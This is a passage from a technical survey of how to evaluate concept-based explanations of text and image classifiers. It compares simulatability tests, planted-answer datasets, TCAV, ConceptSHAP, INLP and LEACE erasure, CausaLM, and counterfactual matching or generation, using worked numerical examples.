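3. It predicts the explained model's output for new texts. It gets no explanations at this stage, since they could give away the answer.

With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, explained model, concept method and prompt for about $7. The best method for finding concepts was non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits activations into additive parts. It also ranked first with two other simulators. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking.

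A more serious problem was that when the simulator could see the class names, explanations made no detectable difference to its score. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, apparently just did the task itself. Explanations helped only when the researchers hid the names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0".

In a follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found problems with both versions. When the names were visible, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any examples or explanations. The explained model had misclassified half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator had to make the same mistake as the model on at least 40% of the misclassified texts. It can do this without any information about the model if the same texts are hard for both to classify.

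Better explanations also did not reliably lead to better scores. In a task of distinguishing dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods each scored 0.712, although one described the concept for "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the class.

When the class names were hidden, a trick explanation with one concept per class, named after that class, performed best. It gives the simulator the meaning of Class_0, "surgeon", but no information about how the model recognises surgeons. Poché and colleagues recommend including this trick in every test with hidden names as a baseline for methods to beat. They also recommend using more texts that the explained model gets wrong.

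Even a perfect simulator would have a problem with correlated concepts. Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, in which the simulator is a very simple program. Using only the features that the explanation names, it finds the most similar real cases and predicts the output that most of them received. AXE never creates artificial inputs, and it ranked the honest explanations higher in all ten of the rigged cases described above.

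But in the imaginary street photos, the presence or absence of a car correctly predicts whether there is a bicycle 90% of the time. Suppose a model receives a label for each object and uses only the bicycle label. If an explanation wrongly names the car label, AXE will predict "bicycle" whenever there is a car and will be right 90% of the time, so the false explanation scores 0.9, while a guess would score 0.5. Finding out that cars have no effect would require running the model on photos with the cars removed, which AXE is designed to avoid.

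### Data with a planted answer

If nobody knows what matters in real data, researchers can make synthetic data and decide what matters in it. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program can draw the same bird without its beak. The training images include birds with missing parts, so that removing a part doesn't produce a kind of image the classifier wasn't trained on.

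*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) stresses the difference between the features that determine the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned something wrong. Either set could serve as ground truth, but an explanation of the model should match the second.

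The two differ whenever the model ignores a planted cue. *OpenXAI* (2022) describes a dataset with features A, B, C and D whose labels depend only on A and B. If C nearly always has the same value as A, a network may learn to use C instead. An explanation that names C would then describe the network correctly but fail to match the answer key. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes the same objection to earlier synthetic datasets. In BARS, the researchers made colour a strong clue to the class, and the network still ignored it at 90%.

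High accuracy only narrows down which features a classifier might be using. One of the tests in *FunnyBirds* uses sets of parts that are sufficient to identify a species, and excludes birds that the classifier misclassifies. A classifier that recognises a species must use at least one sufficient set, but there may be several, and the test scores an explanation against whichever set it matches best. Suppose the beak and wings are enough to identify a species, and so are the feet and tail. An explanation that names the beak and wings would get a perfect score even if the classifier used only the feet and tail.

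Researchers can close this gap by controlling more of the experiment. *OpenXAI* generates independent features and proves that any accurate model must then follow the planted answer. But correlated features made ConExp and TCAV fail, so a test without such features leaves out the hardest part of the problem. *AttributionLab* uses synthetic networks as well as synthetic data. This makes the answer more certain, but the networks are less like the models people want explained.

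Planted answers are still useful for exposing weak indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations directly from 3,200 known features, so the activations didn't depend on a trained model using those features. Some features occurred more often than others, as they do in practice. Four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as success. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

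### From unknown reasons to unknown inputs

The argument at the start of this section treats the answer as hidden inside the model. Hesse and colleagues observe that the model's full causal structure is already available, since the model itself is that structure, but it is too complex for anyone to understand. We can measure a causal concept effect without understanding that structure, by running the model on two inputs.

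This makes the argument's second step false. We can know what an output depends on, in this limited sense, without knowing how the model works. But we don't have the second input, such as the review the diner would have written if the service had been better.

With that text, two of the problems above disappear. If a classifier ignores a planted cue, the measured effect will be zero, which is the right answer. *FunnyBirds* also has a test of this kind, which measures a part's importance by removing it and rerunning the classifier. The blame problem disappears too. If a bird classifier depends on trees, its score will change when the trees do, and a method that reports this is right even if the classifier shouldn't depend on trees.

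The difficulty then becomes how to change the input. Deletion tests also run the model on changed inputs, and the 44-point gap shows how much the results can depend on how those inputs are changed. A counterfactual is defined more strictly than "the text with some words missing", but nobody can check whether an edited version of a real text meets that definition. Abraham and colleagues have people write the edited reviews, which leaves room for human error. Toker and colleagues generate both the original text and its counterfactual from a known causal model, which makes the counterfactual exact but limits the test to a simulated world. With either method, someone still has to choose the concepts and decide whether to measure direct or total effects.

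We need explanation methods because good counterfactual texts are expensive. If we had one for every text, we could measure the effects directly. Instead, researchers can pay for a few thousand, use them to find the most accurate method, and apply it to texts that have no counterfactuals. This works only if the method's accuracy carries over to other texts, concepts and models, and the only direct way to check that is to obtain counterfactuals for those too.

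## Methods that find or remove a concept inside the model

Researchers without counterfactual texts can change the model's activations instead of its input. Most of these methods need texts or images labelled for the concept, but not pairs that differ only in that concept. They also need access to the model's internals.

### TCAV: a nudge towards the concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a "zebra" classifier:

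1. Collect images with stripes and random images without them, and record the activations of one layer for each image.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photo x, calculate how fast the "zebra" score h rises as the activations a(x) move along v: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
4. Report the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

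The user needs to read the activations and calculate gradients, but doesn't have to retrain the model. Thirty images per concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' tests.

S(x) is proportional to a concept effect if changing the concept moves every image's activations by the same amount along v and h is linear over that distance. The average of S(x) times that distance is then the CaCE, measured on the raw score before the model turns it into a probability. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each S(x), so a concept that raises every image's score only slightly still gets the maximum of 1.

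A correlated concept can change the direction of v. In the imaginary street photos, 90% of those with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without a car. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for bicycles and one for cars, each equal to 1 if the object is present and 0 if not, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The "bicycle" score is the first number, so cars have no effect on it.

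1. The average activations are (0.9, 1) with a car and (0.1, 0) without, a difference of (0.8, 1).
2. A least-squares separator divides each difference by the variance within the groups. For cars this is 0.09, all of it noise. For bicycles it is 0.18, because some photos in each group have a bicycle and some don't. The resulting weights are 4.4 and 11.1, so v points along (0.4, 1).
3. The gradient of the "bicycle" score is (1, 0). After scaling v to length 1, S(x) is 0.37 for every photo.
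4. The TCAV score for cars is 1.

Any shift towards bicycles, however small, would produce the same score. This is probably why TCAV gave the colour of a bar the maximum score even though the network did not use the colour.

Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless directions by retraining the separator, typically 500 times, with different random images, and discarding the concept if the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. But the car direction would still pass, because it would tilt the same way each time. Choosing car photos that contain bicycles as often as the random photos do protects better, because it makes the difference in step 2 (0, 1), but the user has to know that bicycles are the problem.

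TCAV did well when Kim and colleagues tested it against an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on captioned photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the picture should stay accurate when the caption is missing, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. But they defined the caption concept using images with all the other pixels shuffled. This broke the correlation between caption and picture, so the test left out the case where TCAV is most likely to fail.

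### ConceptSHAP: credit for recovering the answer

TCAV can also miss concepts that matter only in combination. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present (an exclusive or, XOR). The paper's method searches the activations for a "complete" set of directions, meaning that the model could make its predictions from those directions alone. A person then has to work out what each direction stands for.

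To measure completeness, they keep only the concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from them, and run the rest of the model on the result:

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

ConceptSHAP divides η among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among the members of a team. With m concepts, the credit for concept i is

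s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. In other words, we add the concepts one at a time, note how much η rises when i joins, and average over all possible orders. In the XOR example, either concept alone is useless and both together are enough, so each gets 0.5. The average causal effect of each is zero, because its presence raises the output half of the time and lowers it the other half. Here ConceptSHAP picks up something that the CaCE misses.

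ConceptSHAP also gives credit to concepts that are only correlated with the ones the model uses. In the street photos, a bicycle detector that is always right has η = 1 given the bicycle concept. Given only the car concept, the rebuilding network can predict the bicycle from the car and reach 90% accuracy, so η = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The credit for cars is the average of 0.8 (when cars are added first) and 0 (when bicycles are), which is 0.4. Bicycles get the other 0.6. Cars would get no credit if they occurred independently of bicycles, but even then ConceptSHAP would measure recovered accuracy rather than a change in output, and its scores would not show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

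An experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows how far the two quantities can diverge. They found four concepts in a film-review classifier, with a completeness of 0.97. They then added five snippets typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Before this addition, the average score was 0.516, where higher is more positive.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average score with snippets added | Change |
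|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2: milder negatives ("not", "doesn't") | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3: discussion of the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4: strong praise ("excellent") | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

ConceptSHAP ranks the milder negatives above direct criticism and plot discussion above strong praise, while the changes in output are in the opposite order both times. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with weakly negative reviews that concept 1 can't account for. That is a good reason to give it credit for completeness, but not for its effect. (Reviews with five stray snippets at the end are hardly perfect counterfactuals, of course.)

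### INLP and LEACE: projecting the concept out

Another approach is to delete the concept from the activations and see what happens to the output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do the deletion by iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the part of the activations that it uses. For a concept with two values and a classifier with weights w, scaled to length 1, this replaces x with x − (w · x)w.
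3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value.

Researchers estimate the concept's effect by running the rest of the model on the projected activations and comparing the result with the original output. They must therefore be able to overwrite activations as well as read them.

INLP often takes dozens of rounds, each of which may remove something useful. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the group averages protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining information less. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one step can be enough. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE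 makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations are correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE by removing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. BERT's accuracy at predicting missing words dropped most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

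The choice of method also affects the size of the estimate. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B with LEACE raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing it with SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions, raised the error to 3.24. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. The researchers conclude that SAL damages other information and would have led them to overestimate the effect.

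An estimate from INLP or LEACE equals a concept's effect only if the projection removes everything the later layers could use to recover the concept, and nothing else. Projections tend to leave some of this information in place and to remove other information as well.

Removing a concept with INLP can leave non-linear traces of it. After 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network's accuracy was still 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they could use these traces. If they do, the output will change too little and the concept will seem less important than it is. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network to remove more of the traces. Belrose and colleagues doubt that this can work in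 general. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated.

### What erasure does to a correlated concept

Correlated concepts usually cause the opposite error. The small network from the earlier example turns each CV into two numbers, one for having a degree and one for being a woman, but scores it as 0.3 + 0.4 × the first and ignores the second. As before, half the applicants are women, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women have a degree.

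INLP deletes the second number. The first number still predicts gender with 70% accuracy, because most men have a degree and most women don't, so INLP deletes that too. Every applicant now scores 0.3. Each graduate's score has fallen by 0.40, which appears to be an effect of gender but comes from deleting the information about degrees.

LEACE changes the numbers less. It has to give men and women the same average for each number, so it sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone, adds 0.2 to the first for women and subtracts 0.2 from it for men.

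| Applicant | First number before | After LEACE | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a degree | 1 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Man with a degree | 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Woman without a degree | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Man without a degree | 0 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Before the erasure, men and women with the same education had the same score. Now women score 0.16 higher than men with the same education, so erasing gender has made the score depend directly on gender. The men's average score used to be 0.16 higher than the women's, and both averages are now 0.46.

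ConExp measures that same gap of 0.16. The same holds for any network whose remaining computation is linear, because LEACE equalises the averages and so closes any gap. The gap is a total effect of gender only if gender influences who gets a degree, but LEACE makes the same edit whether or not it does.

The table also shows how a concept can remain after removal. The four values of the first number are all different, so a non-linear classifier could recover every applicant's gender, and a linear one could do so among graduates alone. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that gender can be hidden in activations across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a concept is correlated with the label a model predicts, no edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each label without also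 destroying the linear information about the label.

One test used hospital X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. After LEACE was applied to erase the concept, the tube was harder to predict from the activations alone than from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure would have passed a standard check. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube.

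Their remedy is to equalise the averages within each label instead of overall. If we do this within each level of education in the hiring example, only the second number changes, and the estimated effect of gender is zero, which is the correct direct effect. He and colleagues designed the method for privacy, but it follows the same logic as holding a confounder or mediator fixed. It requires labels for whatever we want to hold fixed.

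### CausaLM: retraining the model to forget

Feder, Oved, Shalit and Reichart built the idea of holding another concept fixed into the training itself. Their method, which Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, tested on BERT, works like this:

1. Continue BERT's original training on the texts in question, with two extra tasks. One is to predict the treated concept, whose effect we want to know, and the other is to predict a control concept that might confound it.
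2. Reverse the sign of the treated concept's contribution to BERT's training, so that BERT becomes worse at representing this concept and stays good at the rest. The total loss is L = L_language + L_control − λL_treated, where λ sets the strength of the forgetting.
3. Train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered one.
4. Run both on the same test texts, add up the absolute differences between their class probabilities for each text, and average over the texts.

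This method requires more access than any of the others, because it needs the training data, the weights and the means to retrain. But it doesn't require the concept to lie along a straight line in the activations. The result equals the effect of removing the concept if the altered BERT has lost that concept and nothing else, and if the two classifiers are otherwise alike.

Feder and colleagues compared the estimates with measured effects. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from film reviews and recorded the change in a sentiment classifier's output. For gender and race, they used templates to generate 33,738 sentences, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and swapped the names and pronouns. The classifier had to identify each sentence's mood. They made three versions of each dataset, each with a stronger correlation between the concept and the label than the last.

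| Concept | Correlation with label | Measured effect | CausaLM | INLP | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | – | 0.010 |
| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | – | 0.094 |
| | Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | – | 0.126 |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| | Gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| | Aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.080 |
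| | Gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.044 |
| | Aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.190 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039. INLP overestimated every effect it was used to estimate, and put the effect of race at 0.591 when the measured effect was 0.014. Feder and colleagues suggest INLP overestimates because it doesn't preserve the control concepts.

The comparison with ConExp is less fair. ConExp was too high in Goyal and colleagues' image experiments, but here it is too low in seven cases out of nine. One reason is that changes in opposite directions can cancel out in ConExp, even without confounding, but not in the measured effect, which averages absolute changes.

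CausaLM's estimates for gender and race also seem too high. The measured effect comes from swapping one gender for the other, but CausaLM removes gender. Suppose a classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.6 for a sentence about a woman, 0.4 for the same sentence about a man, and 0.5 when gender is removed. Swapping changes the probability by 0.2 and removal changes it by 0.1. Whenever the output without the concept lies between the other two, removal has on average half the effect of a swap. Yet CausaLM's estimates are close to the full effect of the swap or above it.

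This is probably because two separately trained classifiers differ somewhat for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these differences add to the estimate. That would also explain why CausaLM's estimate for race in the balanced data was more than three times the measured effect, which was almost zero.

When there is no measured effect to compare against, Feder and colleagues recommend checking what information the altered BERT has lost. In their experiments, a new classifier could predict gender or adjectives from the altered model only slightly better than chance, while accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. They note that this check covers only the listed confounders and that the model may have lost other information too.

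### "Not mentioned" and "positive"

Erasure can't show what would happen if a concept had a different value. The edited activations are meant to be the same whatever the concept's original value was, so there is no way to specify a new one. For a review with a rude waiter, INLP, LEACE and CausaLM each give the same number whether we are asking about a friendly waiter or about a review that doesn't mention the service. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that a concept can only be on or off in their framework.

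Erasing a concept only approximates the effect of not mentioning it. Suppose a classifier adds 0.5 stars for good service, subtracts 1 for bad service and changes nothing if the review doesn't mention service. Half of the reviews praise the service, 20% criticise it and 30% don't mention it, and service is unrelated to everything else. LEACE replaces each review's service information with the average, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.05 stars. For the review that complains about a rude waiter, the estimated change is therefore +1.05. The true change is +1 if the review is rewritten to leave out the service and +1.5 if it is rewritten to praise the waiter.

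In this example, erasure gives a good estimate of what the model would output if the review didn't mention service, but only because the average review is nearly neutral about service. If almost all reviews praised the service, the erased activations would be closer to those of a review that praises it than to those of a review that doesn't mention it. English sentences about a person also usually reveal some properties, such as gender, through pronouns, so there may be no natural text that corresponds to activations with such a property erased.

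### When moving along a direction works

To ask about a positive value, we have to add something to the activations. A common choice is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, multiplied by some strength. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied when such additions change what a language model writes. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, and measured the total probability that a model gives to words expressing the concept. For a small step along v, the change in this probability is approximately

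σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

J converts a change in activations into changes in the scores of all possible next words, and r marks the words that express the concept. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva name the three factors as follows:

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the step changes the output at all. Only a few dozen directions out of thousands had much capacity in a given context.
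- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), is small if the concept's words are very unlikely in this context, or already almost certain.
- **Alignment**, Corr(r, Jv), is whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

Low capacity reduced the effect of a step by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding the concept made its words less likely. In one example, the model read "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and the researchers added the direction for green. The last word had over three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last word.

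This is a problem for any method that uses one direction per concept, as TCAV does. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts. For most of the models, these directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that was best in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment when they moved it to another. TCAV's derivative is specific to each input, so it would show a reversal, but it measures change in the raw score and so leaves out responsiveness. In a classifier with two classes, the same small push on one raw score changes the probability about 25 times less when the probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5.

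Larger steps risk producing activations that no real text would produce, like the 1.2 degrees in the hiring example. While the models' writing stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already among the most likely 2.5%. Probability shifted substantially to other words only when the steps were large enough to make the text less fluent, and such output is poor evidence of how the model treats ordinary inputs.

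Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Adding these probes' directions worked better than adding those of ordinary probes, with median improvements of 17% to 118% depending on the model. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, which means that much of what makes an ordinary probe's direction ineffective contributes little to detection. But they measured how well a direction makes a model express a concept, not how a concept in the input affects a classifier's decision. A direction that is very good at making a model write about rude waiters could still poorly approximate the effect of a rude waiter in a review on that decision.

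## Methods that stand in for the missing counterfactual

The individual effect of service on the lobster review's score is f(counterfactual) − f(original), and only the first term is unknown. Some methods find or write a text to replace the counterfactual and run the explained model on it. Others train a second model to predict what the explained model would output. The first approach gives wrong estimates when the text is a poor substitute, and the second when the two models behave differently. Unlike erasure, both can estimate the effect of changing a concept to a particular new value, such as good service.

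### Flipping a label

S-Learner is a popular method for estimating treatment effects, which Abraham and colleagues adapted to explain classifiers:

1. Run the explained model on a set of reviews and record its scores.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts these scores from the four concept labels alone.
3. For a new review, predict the labels with small classifiers, change service from negative to positive, and take the difference between the regression's two outputs.

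The regression includes every listed concept, so it can separate the effect of a degree from that of gender, which a comparison of average scores can't do. But it adds the concepts' contributions (on the log-odds scale), so it can't represent an effect that depends on another concept.

Suppose a classifier returns the probability that a review is positive, and good service raises that probability only if the food is good. The last column shows the best-fitting regression when all four combinations of good or bad food and service are equally common.

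| Food | Service | Explained model | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Good | Bad | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Bad | Good | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The true effect of service is 0.40 with good food and zero with bad food, while S-Learner estimates 0.28 and 0.12. Both pairs average 0.20, so S-Learner gets the global explanation right despite getting every local one wrong. Adding an interaction term for food and service would fix this example. But four concepts with three values each have 81 combinations, and many will be rare in a training set of 1,755 reviews.

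S-Learner also gives the same explanation for all reviews with the same labels. If the classifier reacts more strongly to a rude waiter than to a slow one, the regression averages the two effects. More data doesn't help much. When Wu and colleagues added human-edited reviews to the regression's training set, its error hardly changed.

### Borrowing another review

We can avoid the regression by running the explained model on a real review that has the new concept value. The simplest version, which Abraham and colleagues call Approx, picks a random review with good service whose other predicted labels match the original's. For the lobster review, a suitable match is a toy example from Gat and colleagues: "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The explained model processes all the concepts together, so the estimate accounts for interactions between them.

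However, the matched review is by a different writer and describes a pizza instead of the lobster. If the classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, any difference in length becomes part of the estimated effect of service. Gat and colleagues point out that if writing style is unrelated to the concept, such differences only add noise to an average effect. For a single review, the error can be large. There may also be no match, since some combinations of labels never occur in the pool.

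The causal graph determines what to match on. To estimate the effect of service, we have to match on food, ambiance and noise, which share a common cause with it. We should not match on the overall star rating, because the rating is an effect of service. Among four-star reviews, one with a friendly waiter probably describes worse food or decor than one with a rude waiter. The classifier would give both about four stars, so service would seem to have no effect.

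Matching on propensity scores, a standard technique in medicine, also works badly here. The score is the estimated probability that a case received the treatment, which here means that a review is positive about the service. Gat and colleagues found that this matching did no better than picking a review at random, probably because the treatment is easy to predict from the text, so the score is close to 0 or 1 and contains little information about anything else in the review.

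### Learning which texts are similar

A third option is to match on the text itself. A language model encodes each review as a vector, and we choose the review with good service whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original's. Ordinary encoders did about as well as Approx. They measure general similarity, so they may match the original to a review that also mentions lobster, even if that review complains about the decor.

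Gat and colleagues therefore train an encoder for each concept. They compare each review with four sets of texts, shown here for a change to positive service.

| Set | Toy example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | ChatGPT changes only the service |
| Matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Real reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise |
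| Wrong edits | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | ChatGPT changes another concept, here ambiance |
| Wrong matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Real reviews that differ on the other concepts |

The training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls a review towards a positive set and pushes it away from a negative one:

loss = −log [ Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / (Σ₊ exp(s/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s/τ)) ].

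Here s is the cosine similarity between the review and a text, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and negative sets, and the constant τ is 0.1. If the lobster review has a similarity of 0.8 to the counterfactual and 0.6 to the wrong edit, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities were swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

The four sets form six pairs, and the total loss has one term for each. Together, these terms train the encoder to rank counterfactuals first, then matches, then wrong edits, then wrong matches. Wrong edits share almost all their words with the original, so without them the encoder could learn to rank a text highly just because its wording is similar.

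The learned encoder was the best matching method that Gat and colleagues tested. With an ordinary pool of reviews, removing any one of the four sets from its training made little difference, changing the average error by no more than 0.02. The sets mattered only when the researchers added human-written counterfactuals or wrong edits to the pool. Concept labels from ChatGPT worked as well as human ones.

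The pool of candidates limits how well matching works. Adding the human-written counterfactuals to the pool cut the encoder's average error from 0.52 to 0.09, so the encoder can find a good match if one exists. In another test, on tweets, the pool contained only tweets about other subjects, and the encoder did only slightly better than random matching.

It is also unclear which kind of encoder is best. Gat and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to predict star ratings, and it did worse than the same type of encoder without fine-tuning, as we would expect if it matches reviews by their rating. But on Toker and colleagues' newer benchmark, the best method overall was matching with the representations of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset.

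### Averaging several matches

A simple improvement is to average the model's outputs over several matches. If the output for match i is f(counterfactual) + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then the error of the average over K matches has standard deviation σ/√K. Averaging ten matches would reduce a standard deviation of 0.30 to about 0.09.

But the best matches are used first, so each added match tends to be less similar to the original. With the learned encoder, the error fell as matches were added, up to about 20, and then rose. With 100 matches it was as large as with one. As with edits, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the matches share, such as a difference in style between the original and the rest of the pool.

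Averaging helped every method that Gat and colleagues tested, including random matching, so an improvement from averaging is not evidence that the matches are good.

Averaging over writers suits Abraham and colleagues' definition of the individual effect better than Toker and colleagues' definition, which also holds the writing fixed. Under that definition, a terse diner's counterfactual would also be terse, so an average over many writers may be a poor estimate of the model's output on it.

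### Having a language model write the text

A language model can write the missing review instead. The prompt contains the original review, the concept to change, its new value and the concepts to hold fixed. This is similar to editing photos with a VAE, but it works on text and doesn't require training a generator. It also needs no pool of reviews, and it keeps most of the original wording, so the new review is still about lobster and still terse.

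Gat and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with the instruction alone and with the instruction plus three worked examples. The examples reduced the error slightly and required only twelve human-written edits across all four concepts. Both versions were more accurate than every matching method that used the ordinary pool.

However, the examples given to GPT-3 have to show actual edits. Wu and colleagues gave it either human edits or pairs of different reviews whose labels differed in one concept. Such pairs don't show how to change one concept and leave the rest of a review alone. For one of the explained models, GPT-3's error rose from 0.49 with the human edits to 0.76 with the pairs.

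The best generator that Gat and colleagues tested was T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on thousands of human edits. Its lead over ChatGPT may be partly an artefact, because some annotators wrote edits for both the training set and the test set, so T5 could have learned their habits.

To guard against edits that change too much, researchers can run concept classifiers on each edit and discard it if a concept other than the intended one has changed. Gat and colleagues used such a filter on the edits used to train their encoder. Without it, the encoder ranked wrong edits above valid matches. The filter can't detect changes outside the list of concepts, such as a more enthusiastic tone.

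The other drawback is that generation is slow. The reported time for one explanation was 2.45 seconds with ChatGPT, 0.84 with T5 and 0.03 with the learned encoder. For 100 explanations, the times were 245, 84 and 0.27 seconds, hence the claim that matching is up to 1,000 times faster. But the generators' times for 100 explanations are exactly 100 times their times for one, so this figure compares generators processing texts one at a time with an encoder processing them together.

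### Training a copy that imagines the change

A Causal Proxy Model doesn't need counterfactual text when it produces an explanation. Wu and colleagues copy the explained model, including its weights, and train the copy to do two things. Let f be the explained model, q the copy, x a review and x̃ an approximate counterfactual in which the service is good. H(a, b) is the cross-entropy between two sets of class probabilities, which is smallest when b equals a.

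- Given the original review, the copy should return what the explained model returns. The loss is H(f(x), q(x)).
- Given the original review and a signal that means "good service", it should return what the explained model returns for the counterfactual. The loss is H(f(x̃), q(x, signal)).

In the lobster example, the explained model gives five stars a probability of 0.70 when the waiter is friendly. The copy must learn to output 0.70 when given the rude-waiter text and the signal. To explain a new review, we add the signal, run the copy, and subtract the explained model's output for the original review.

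In the input version, the signal is an invented word added to the end of the review, and each change has its own word. The training loss is the first loss plus three times the second.

The hidden-state version adds nothing to the text. It reserves part of the copy's activations for each concept (192 numbers in one layer of BERT) and gives the signal by an interchange intervention:

1. Run the copy on any other review with good service, and save the 192 numbers reserved for service.
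2. Run it on the lobster review, but overwrite the same 192 numbers with the saved ones.
3. Adjust the weights so that the output is closer to f(x̃).

The second review can describe terrible food and come from a different writer. The saved numbers are the only clue that the service should be good, so the copy has to learn to store information about service in them. A smaller loss also trains the copy so that each concept's label can be predicted from that concept's numbers.

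Wu and colleagues tested whether the reserved numbers contain the signal by taking them from a random review instead, regardless of what it said about service. This raised the error from 0.47 to 0.72 for RoBERTa, another small language model. They also calculated which words influenced the output through the numbers reserved for service. For one review, these included "friendly" and "waiter" but also "delicious", which described the pasta, so the separation isn't perfect.

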